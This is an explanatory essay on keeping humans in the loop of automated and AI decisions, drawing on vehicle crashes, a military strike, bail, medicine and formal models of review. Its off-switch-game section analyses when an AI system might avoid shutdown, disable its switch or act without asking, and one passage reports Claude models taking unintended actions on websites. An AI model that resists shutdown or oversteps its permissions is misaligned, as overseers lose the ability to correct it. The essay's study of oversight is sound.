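Driverless car companies employ people who can connect to a car and help when it gets stuck. Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the crash, but it had started moving again less than two seconds after the impact. One reported seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the car was already pulling over.

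The remote staff could still have helped afterward. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still. But Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services; a bystander called them. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic.

Waiting also does harm. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. The rule for hospital alerts can also be used here. If blocking a lane for a minute counts as one unit of harm and dragging a person counts as 10,000, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above about 0.01%. After the car hits something the software can't identify, the chance is surely higher.

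Remote control is better suited to dangers that last. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. That is fast enough to keep cars away from a fire that will burn for hours, provided an official sends the notice, but too slow to help someone who has just stepped into the road.

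### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets.

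There is still no official public explanation of the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. The UN mission, which is separate from the Pentagon's inquiry, cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

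Press reports go further, but they rely on officials' descriptions of an unpublished review. In September Bloomberg reported that those officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Newsweek reported that warnings were ignored. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, repeats Bloomberg's findings, but its headline overstates them because the Pentagon has published nothing and AI was only one of the reported causes.

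Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

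These accounts could all be true. Software can work as designed, recommend a school because its records are old, and pass the recommendation to a person who approves it. The public doesn't know what data Maven had on the site, whether it showed how old the data was, who reviewed the recommendation, what warnings they received or how long they spent on it. Without those facts, no one can say how much of the blame belongs to the software, the intelligence or the people who used them.

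Knowing that a human made the final decision wouldn't tell us much either, because that person may have had little time to check the target. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work and checked every target that day, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. The real number of teams isn't public, and planners may have checked many targets long before the war.

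A school also stays in one place, unlike a pedestrian who suddenly appears in the road, so someone could have checked the site days or months before the strike. If the reviewers were short of time, it was because of the pace commanders had set, which the commanders could have changed.

### Setting limits before anything goes wrong

A person can prevent harm only if the time between the first usable warning and the harm is longer than the time needed to notice, understand and act. In the cases so far, the time available has ranged from hours to a fraction of a second:

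| Situation | Time available | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's hospital alert | Up to 12 hours | Read the chart, visit the patient and call a physician |
| Cars near a fire | Minutes or more | Order the fleet to stay away |
| Tempe crash | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 0.2 from the alarm | Brake, if already watching the road |
| Cruise car's second movement | About 0.05 seconds after it stopped | Nothing |

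Designers can change some of these times. Uber could have sounded the alarm earlier, and Cruise could have made its car wait. Driving at 25 mph instead of 44 also helps, but it only cuts the warning needed in the Tempe calculation from 2.9 seconds to 2.3. Most of the remaining time is the driver's reaction time, which slowing down doesn't shorten.

AI agents that use websites and other software pose a similar problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. An agent can send a message or delete a file faster than a person can read what it is about to do. A developer who wants a person to approve such steps has to make the software wait for approval or deny the agent permission to take them.

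Limits set in advance can also cause harm. Uber's one-second pause and Cruise's rule about pulling over were safety measures, but each made an accident worse or harder to avoid. Cruise's rule depended on the software correctly identifying what had happened, which is least likely in an unusual situation. A rule to stay still after any unexplained impact would have protected the woman even though the software had misidentified the crash. Volvo's brakes could have helped Herzberg because they didn't depend on Uber's labels. Planners could require a recent image of a site before the software is allowed to recommend it as a military target.

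No single limit is right everywhere. A car that stays still after a collision is fairly safe on a city street at 9:30 at night, but on a freeway the next driver may hit it at 65 mph. The designers have to decide in advance how the car should respond on each kind of road, and test whether it can reliably detect which kind it is on.

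## Why keep a human in the loop?

Limits set in advance cover only the situations designers thought of, so organisations often add a person who can step in. Adding a person doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when employees took part.

There are five main arguments for keeping a human in the loop. People know facts that the data lack, and they can notice that a system has the wrong goal. They can answer for a decision and listen to the person it affects. They can also hold back an irreversible action. These arguments require reviewers with different powers, so a reviewer who satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

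### Facts with no box on the form

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated system for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver, which included a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but it hid the kind of need the form was supposed to record.

Software can use only the facts it was built to receive, whereas a person can take in an unexpected fact and ask what the rule is for. The assessor who filled in this form had visited the amputee, but what the assessor learned made no difference because the form had no place for it. The argument therefore supports giving people the authority to depart from the form, which has its own risks.

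The best reason to worry about those risks is Meehl's evidence that extra information rarely helped experts beat a formula. A reviewer who spots one real exception to the formula may also imagine several others. Designers can add a checkbox for missing limbs, and language models can read a caseworker's notes, so fewer facts are now available only to people. The case for human review is strongest when a fact is unrecorded but easy to verify and its effect is obvious, as with an amputation.

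### Noticing that the goal is wrong

A reviewer who knows what a programme is for may notice when it serves a different goal. Measuring accuracy can't reveal this, because accuracy is measured against the recorded target, which may be wrong. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to combine people and software, distinguishes technical failures, such as a drop in accuracy, from failures that depend on context, such as an accurate prediction that leads to an illegal decision.

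However, someone who reviews one case at a time will struggle to notice a flawed target, because each decision may look reasonable even when the overall pattern is not. The doctors in the care-management programme barely corrected for its flawed target, and researchers found the flaw by comparing thousands of patients.

Reviewers may also have questionable goals of their own. Punzi and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers sometimes confirm stereotypes about vulnerable groups and check less when they feel an affinity with the case.

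The argument therefore supports giving someone data on whole groups and the power to change the target more than it supports having someone approve every decision. People who review individual cases can still report problems, as the Michigan nurses did when they complained about sepsis alerts.

### Someone to answer for the decision

People harmed by a bad decision can question an official, sue a company or vote against a minister, but they can't do any of this to a program. Software can also make it hard to tell who is responsible, because the decision seems to come from nobody. Naming a human decision-maker solves that problem, but it doesn't give that person control over what happens.

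In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. News reports blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring filter problems, and designers had left out the display the operators needed.

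Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to the crew. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

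Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Under the certification rules, the autopilot counted as working correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. Elish points out that this left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

The Uber crash in Tempe is less clear. Within days, the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but other people had designed the alarm that sounded late and switched off Volvo's emergency brakes.

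Operators don't always get the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known about the software fault, which investigators had already spent months examining when the accidents became public.

Experiments suggest that people tend to hold the human member of a human–AI team responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four studies in which about 1,800 participants considered a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing indicated which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other team member was an AI than when it was a person.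 They did so even when they imagined being that human.

The cases were imaginary, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. The results don't show that the extra blame was unfair, because a person often has more control than the software. But they suggest that a reviewer can end up with the blame even if nobody intends it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a harmful medicine and the nurse misses the mistake, the nurse gets the blame instead of the chatbot's provider.

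Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't be accountable in a way that serves justice. The dispute is about which people should be held accountable. A fair rule would make each person answer for what they could see and change in time. The nurse would answer for careless checking, unless the workload made careful checking impossible, in which case the managers would answer for the workload.

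### A chance to put one's case

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions make officials give reasons precisely because nobody can see how they think and because they are prone to bias. Defenders of automation sometimes say it is unfair to demand explanations only from software, since human minds are just as opaque, but that opacity is a reason to keep these protections when software takes over.

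A hearing lets people correct mistakes, add facts and describe mitigating circumstances. It also treats them as people whose account matters. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the system. Ji asks whether people can understand, question and reshape the decisions they are subject to.

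A hearing may still fail to correct a computer's error. Over about 20 years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of faulty software. The postmasters had trials, but a trial offers little protection if the court presumes the computer is right. Hearings also cost money, which reduces the savings from automation.

The need for a human listener is also less obvious than it once was. A language model could take down an applicant's story at midnight, ask follow-up questions and correct a wrong address at once, which may be better than waiting weeks for a caseworker. But some people want to argue that a rule shouldn't apply to them, or to ask for mercy. Whether to make an exception depends on what the organisation owes people, so a person with authority over the rule should decide and be prepared to defend the decision.

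### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Delaying a decision is often worthwhile when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a benefits office is about to stop a tenant's housing payments, and there is a 5% chance that the tenant is entitled to them. Waiting a month for documents would settle the question. If paying someone who isn't entitled for a month costs one unit, waiting costs 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units on average.

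If back pay can correct most of the mistake, wrongly stopping the payments might do two units of harm. The expected harm of stopping them now is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units, so the office shouldn't wait. But if the tenant would lose their home, the harm might be 100 units. The expected harm of stopping now is five units, and waiting is much better, even though the office is just as sure of its facts.

Delay can do permanent harm too. A patient with sepsis may die while staff seek a second opinion, and a new applicant may have no money for food while the office checks documents. Software can also wait without human involvement. Waiting is useful only if a person or the software uses the time to learn more or get help, which did not happen during the one-second pause in Uber's braking software. A person is most useful during the wait when learning more means phoning an employer or visiting a home.

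Some permanent choices are also hard because they may change what a person values. Ji discusses such decisions, including choosing a career. A forecast can estimate the chance of success but not whether the person will want the life that success brings. Showing a precise probability may make the choice seem more settled than it is.

### When should a system pass a case on?

Reviewing every case is expensive, so designers need a rule for choosing which ones a person should see. The standard one is Chow's rule, published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

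Let e be the probability that the system's best answer is wrong, C_e the cost of an error and C_r the cost of a review. A correct answer costs nothing. If the system answers, the expected cost is e × C_e. If it passes the case on, the cost is C_r. It should therefore:

pass the case on when e × C_e > C_r, or e > C_r / C_e

Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit application does $500 of harm and a review costs $40. The system should pass on any application with more than a 40/500, or 8%, chance of error. Here is what happens with 1,000 applications if reviewers are always right:

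| Chance that the system is wrong | Applications | Cost if the system decides | Cost if a person reviews | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | $3,500 | $28,000 | System |
| 5% | 200 | $5,000 | $8,000 | System |
| 30% | 100 | $15,000 | $4,000 | Person |

Letting the system decide everything costs $23,500, and reviewing everything costs $40,000. Chow's rule sends only the last 100 applications to a person and costs $12,500.

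When there are two possible answers and both mistakes are equally bad, the rule sends uncertain cases to review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review is 0.2 times as bad as an error. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and sends everything in between to review. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, add that a review must be less than half as bad as an error, because a random guess is right half the time.

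If one mistake is worse than the other, the band is no longer centred on 50%. In the hospital example, missing a deteriorating patient is nine times as bad as a needless alert, and we can assume that having a nurse read the chart is half as bad as a needless alert. If a needless alert counts as a loss of 1, then for a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 1 − p for an automatic alert, 9p for silence and 0.5 for a chart review. The system should alert by itself above 50%, stay silent below about 5.6%, and ask the nurse about everyone in between. Without the nurse, it would have to use a single threshold of 10%.

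Chow's rule relies on accurate probabilities, which real systems can only estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. In the benefits example, suppose the system is wrong about 10% of the 700 applications for which it reports a 1% chance of error. Those 70 mistakes would cost $35,000, while reviewing all 700 applications would cost $28,000, but the rule sends none of them to a person.

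Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which resemble earlier cases that turned out in different ways, from novel ones. A well-calibrated system assigns low confidence to ambiguous cases, but designers often need a separate filter to detect novel ones.

### Choosing between the system and the reviewer

Punzi and colleagues point out that the cases a system finds hard may be hard for people too. Suppose the system is wrong about 30% of the 100 difficult benefit applications and reviewers are wrong about 20%. If each error costs $500 and each review costs $40, the average cost per application is $150 when the system decides and $140 when a reviewer does. If reviewers are wrong 25% of the time, their average rises to $165, and the system should decide even though it is wrong more often.

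Learning to defer is a method that takes the reviewer's strengths into account. If e_S is the system's chance of error on a case and e_H is the reviewer's, the system should:

pass the case on when e_S × C_e > e_H × C_e + C_r

A simple version has three steps:

1. Developers train one model to answer the question.
2. They train another to predict when the reviewer will be wrong, using past cases with both the reviewer's answer and the correct one.
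3. For each new case, the software compares the two chances of error and adds the cost of review.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train the part of a system that answers cases and the part that passes cases to a human. The system can then specialise in the cases that the human finds difficult.

Punzi and colleagues use the moderation of an online forum as an example. With invented error rates, and a review that costs 8% as much as an error, the two methods treat messages as follows:

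| Message | Software wrong | Moderator wrong | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abuse | 2% | 4% | Software decides | Software decides |
| Sarcasm | 30% | 10% | Moderator decides | Moderator decides |
| New coded slang | 30% | 35% | Moderator decides | Software decides |

The method needs past cases with known correct answers, which are scarce for decisions such as bail. Its model of the reviewer can also become outdated when experienced staff leave or the workload doubles.

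Both methods also measure errors against the recorded target. If that target is a poor proxy for the real goal, the system may decide with high confidence the cases that most need human review, instead of passing them to a person. Explaining the value of review when the goal is in doubt requires a different model.

### Why doubt about the goal makes a veto valuable

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot designed to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The person can judge whether the action would be good for them, but can't write down everything they want in advance.

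Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Asking a perfect reviewer, who allows only good actions: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Asking a reviewer who is right 80% of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

Without review, the action isn't worth taking, but proposing it is worthwhile even with the fallible reviewer. The veto is valuable because the action might be bad and the reviewer can often tell. If the reviewer decided by tossing a coin, the value of proposing the action would be −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

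Now suppose the action is 95% likely to be good and 5% likely to be bad. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Asking the same reviewer, who is right 80% of the time, has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. Review now lowers the expected value because blocking good actions loses more than blocking bad ones saves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot, asking a perfect reviewer is never worse than its best alternative, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. But a robot that is certain about the goal has no reason to accept a veto from someone who makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of human error, in which the supervisor can't tell apart options of nearly equal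 value.

It is sometimes better for a system to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

An overconfident system may treat a competent adult like the toddler. Suppose the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, but the system estimates 95% and 5%. It calculates that asking would lower the expected value from 8.5 to 7.4, so it acts without asking. The true expected value of doing so is −2, compared with 3.2 for asking. So when the goal is in doubt, designers shouldn't rely only on the system's own estimate to decide when it must ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident systems are hard to correct, and that systems with too much doubt aren't much use.

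In their simplified game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when a system has information the person lacks, the best strategy sometimes avoids shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, a manager who sees only a request to restart a server during business hours will sensibly refuse it, even if the software has detected a fault that makes the restart necessary. The paper also finds that adding a limited communication channel can make the best strategy defer to the person less often.

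### When review pays

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula for the value of asking a fallible reviewer. Let p be the probability that an action is good, G its average gain if it is good and L its average loss if it is bad. Let a be the share of good actions that the reviewer approves, b the share of bad actions that the reviewer blocks and c the cost of review, which their formula leaves out. Then:

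value of review = p × a × G − (1 − p) × (1 − b) × L − c

Acting without review is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L. Subtracting this from the value of review shows that review beats acting when:

(1 − p) × b × L > p × (1 − a) × G + c

In words, the losses that the reviewer prevents must be greater than the gains that the reviewer blocks plus the cost of review. Review must also be worth more than doing nothing, which requires:

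p × a × G > (1 − p) × (1 − b) × L + c

The same reviewer can therefore be worth having in one job and not in another. If review is free and the reviewer recognises good and bad actions equally well, the reviewer has to be right more than 57% of the time in the 60% example and more than 90% in the 95% example.

Review can also make sense for a system that is nearly always right if its rare mistakes are terrible. In the 95% example, suppose a bad action loses 50 instead of 20. Acting at once is then worth 7 and asking the 80% reviewer is worth 7.1, so a free review is slightly better than none.

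A reviewer who approves everything has a = 1 and b = 0. Acting with that review is worth the same as acting without it, minus the cost of review, c. In the 60% example that is −2 − c, so an organisation that acts because "a person checks every case" does worse than if it had done nothing.

Newer models describe the burden of review in more detail. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or check. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always checks and can only permit the action or stop it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for asking and another for checking, so a request incurs a penalty even if the person approves it without checking.

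### If reviewers are often wrong

Finding out how often reviewers catch errors takes experiments and field studies. If reviewers turned out to add nothing to the software's accuracy, the argument from missing facts would fail, because it relies on reviewers using those facts well. The arguments for passing difficult decisions to reviewers and for giving them a veto would fail for the same reason. People who study results across whole groups might still discover a wrong goal, but reviewers of individual cases would not help with that.

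If a document or test result could settle the question no matter who read it, waiting for it would still make sense. Being answerable for a decision depends more on having control over it than on getting it right. An official who makes mistakes can still explain a decision, correct it or resign over it, but someone who has no time to read the file or no power to change the result can't fairly answer for the decision.

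Of the reasons to keep a human in the loop, the right to be heard depends least on accuracy. People generally think a defendant is entitled to speak before sentencing, without first asking for proof that this improves sentences. For a hearing to be real, the person needs to know the reasons for the decision and be able to bring new evidence, and the listener must be willing and able to change the result.

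Granting that right may lower the average value of decisions. If hearings had the same effect as the fallible reviewer in the 95% example, the average would fall from 8.5 to 7.4. An organisation might owe people a hearing anyway, but it should then defend hearings as a matter of fairness and not claim that they make its decisions more accurate. It can reduce the loss by holding hearings only for people who ask, provided that asking is easy.

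## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

People usually do better with AI than without it, but they often do worse than the AI would have done alone. They catch some of its mistakes but also change some of its right answers to wrong ones. Most experiments report only the net effect on accuracy, so there is much less evidence on how often reviewers stop rare, serious errors.

### Augmentation without synergy

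Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured augmentation, which is how much better people do with AI than alone, and synergy, which is how much better the combination does than the stronger of the two working alone. The experiments scored performance in many different ways, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

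g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread, and the full formula also corrects for small samples. The overall g for augmentation was 0.53, which means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. For synergy, g was −0.35, so people and AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone.

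An organisation that needs a person to make the decision, for legal or ethical reasons, will care most about augmentation. One that could let the software decide should look at synergy, because it could be paying a reviewer who makes the results less accurate than the software's own.

The synergy figure is less certain. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. When the researchers excluded eight outlying experiments, g shrank to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace.

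AI agents did almost all the work for this analysis. They followed citations from an initial set of papers to 15,495 records, screened the abstracts, assessed the 2,403 papers that looked relevant and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked 30 more. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, if 5% of the papers contained such a mistake, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in five. Smaller experiments also tended to report more augmentation, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results.

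### Birds and fake reviews

The same team found much the same pattern two years earlier. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and estimated a g of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two analyses share almost no experiments, so a few odd studies are unlikely to explain the result.

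The 2024 analysis also identified when combining helps. If people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both of them, with a g of 0.46. If the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One group of researchers had tested both situations with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
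|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. With the hotel reviews, both would be right 40% of the time (0.55 × 0.73), and exactly one would be right 48% of the time. To reach 69% overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those disagreements. If they had always sided with the AI, they would have been right in more than two-thirds of them. With the birds, people picked the right answer in about 86% of disagreements, compared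 with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

Organisations have most reason to automate a task when the AI is better at it than their staff. Staff are also worst at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones on these tasks, which is a problem for human oversight.

The type of work also mattered in the 2024 results. Combining people and AI hurt performance when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the effect was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Someone editing a draft can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the rest, whereas a reviewer of a yes-or-no decision can only accept or reject it.

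### Doctors with flawed advice

An average can't show how people respond when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its normal suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

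Physicians given normal suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions in half their cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This gap is an average over all cases, so it understates the effect of the flawed suggestions. If both groups did equally well on the cases with good suggestions, the gap on the other half was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

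The medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would mislead doctors. A false laboratory result or a colleague's bad advice might have done as much harm, and no group in the trial received either. The trial therefore can't establish automation bias in the strict sense, a special readiness to believe a machine. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes has reason to worry whatever the cause, because the doctors in the trial had recently been trained to catch them and still missed many.

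Experience helps more than a short course seems to. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

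| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see little reason to pay for experienced readers. When the suggestions were incorrect, even the most experienced group rated no more than half of the mammograms correctly.

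### Changing the wrong answers

Researchers can test whether people defer to machines in particular by giving the same advice under two labels. Sele and Chugunova (2024) came close to this in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. The advice came from either a statistical model or other participants. The researchers chose human estimates that nearly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate. The students followed the advice more closely when it came from the model, which is some evidence that people give machines extra trust.

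Students who could adjust the algorithm's advice made it less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust it when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong. In their Oxford Law Blogs summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova add that students also tended to make smaller adjustments to the worst advice. Yet being able to adjust the advice increased students' willingness to use the algorithm by seven percentage points. An organisation that adds a human reviewer could therefore make its system more accepted but less accurate.

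The students had little chance of spotting the worst advice because they knew only what was in the people's profiles. A caseworker who has met an applicant is better placed to spot bad advice. In an experiment that the European Commission published in 2025, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany assessed applicants with advice from an AI system. Despite their knowledge of the job, they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

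Discrimination, like a flawed target, is hard to notice when reviewers look at one case at a time. The professionals might have been better at catching an obvious error, such as a wrong salary figure.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. If an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40 of the mistakes but changes 5% of the 900 right answers raises the number of mistakes to 105.

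Doctors seem to leave a lot of good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning in that trial, even though it did well by itself.

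### A bail score in Wisconsin

Field trials of human review are rare, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran one in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A judge there decides whether to release each defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about age and criminal history, estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. In 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly chose whether to show the judge the recommendation.

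The recommendation changed few decisions. Judges' decisions differed from it in 30% of cases when they didn't see it and in about 25% when they did. In most of these disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

The trial had the same problem of selective labels as the New York bail study, but random assignment gets around part of it. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, 750 of whom would cause no trouble if released on a signature. Judges who see the score release 600 of those 750, and judges who don't see it release 580. That means bail was demanded needlessly from 150 people in the first group and 170 in the second, a difference of 20. The researchers don't need to know the 750, because it is about the same in both groups and cancels out. The difference depends only on the released defendants, whose behaviour is on record.

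Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. Judges who saw the score made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who didn't.

No group of defendants had their bail set by the score alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have produced. Even with that uncertainty, following the score automatically would have led to more needless demands for cash bail, without significantly reducing the number of released people who then caused trouble. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and it was harsher than the judges too. The judges therefore made better decisions than the score would have made alone, but having the score didn't improve their decisions.

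This seems to conflict with the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model chose better than judges did, but the two studies tested different things. The New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of cases, while the Wisconsin score adds up a few points, and its recommendation also reflects how much risk the county was willing to take. Llama 3 had no training on bail outcomes and is much less capable than current models. The Wisconsin results are also interim and cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

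Whether the judges or the score did better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judges did better if demanding bail needlessly is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to demand it from someone who then misses court. At lower ratios, the data weren't enough to tell which did better.

### When judges overrule a score

American judges don't seem to follow risk scores blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found frequent overrides, small effects on decisions and no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time, whereas some critics expect judges to become dependent on software.

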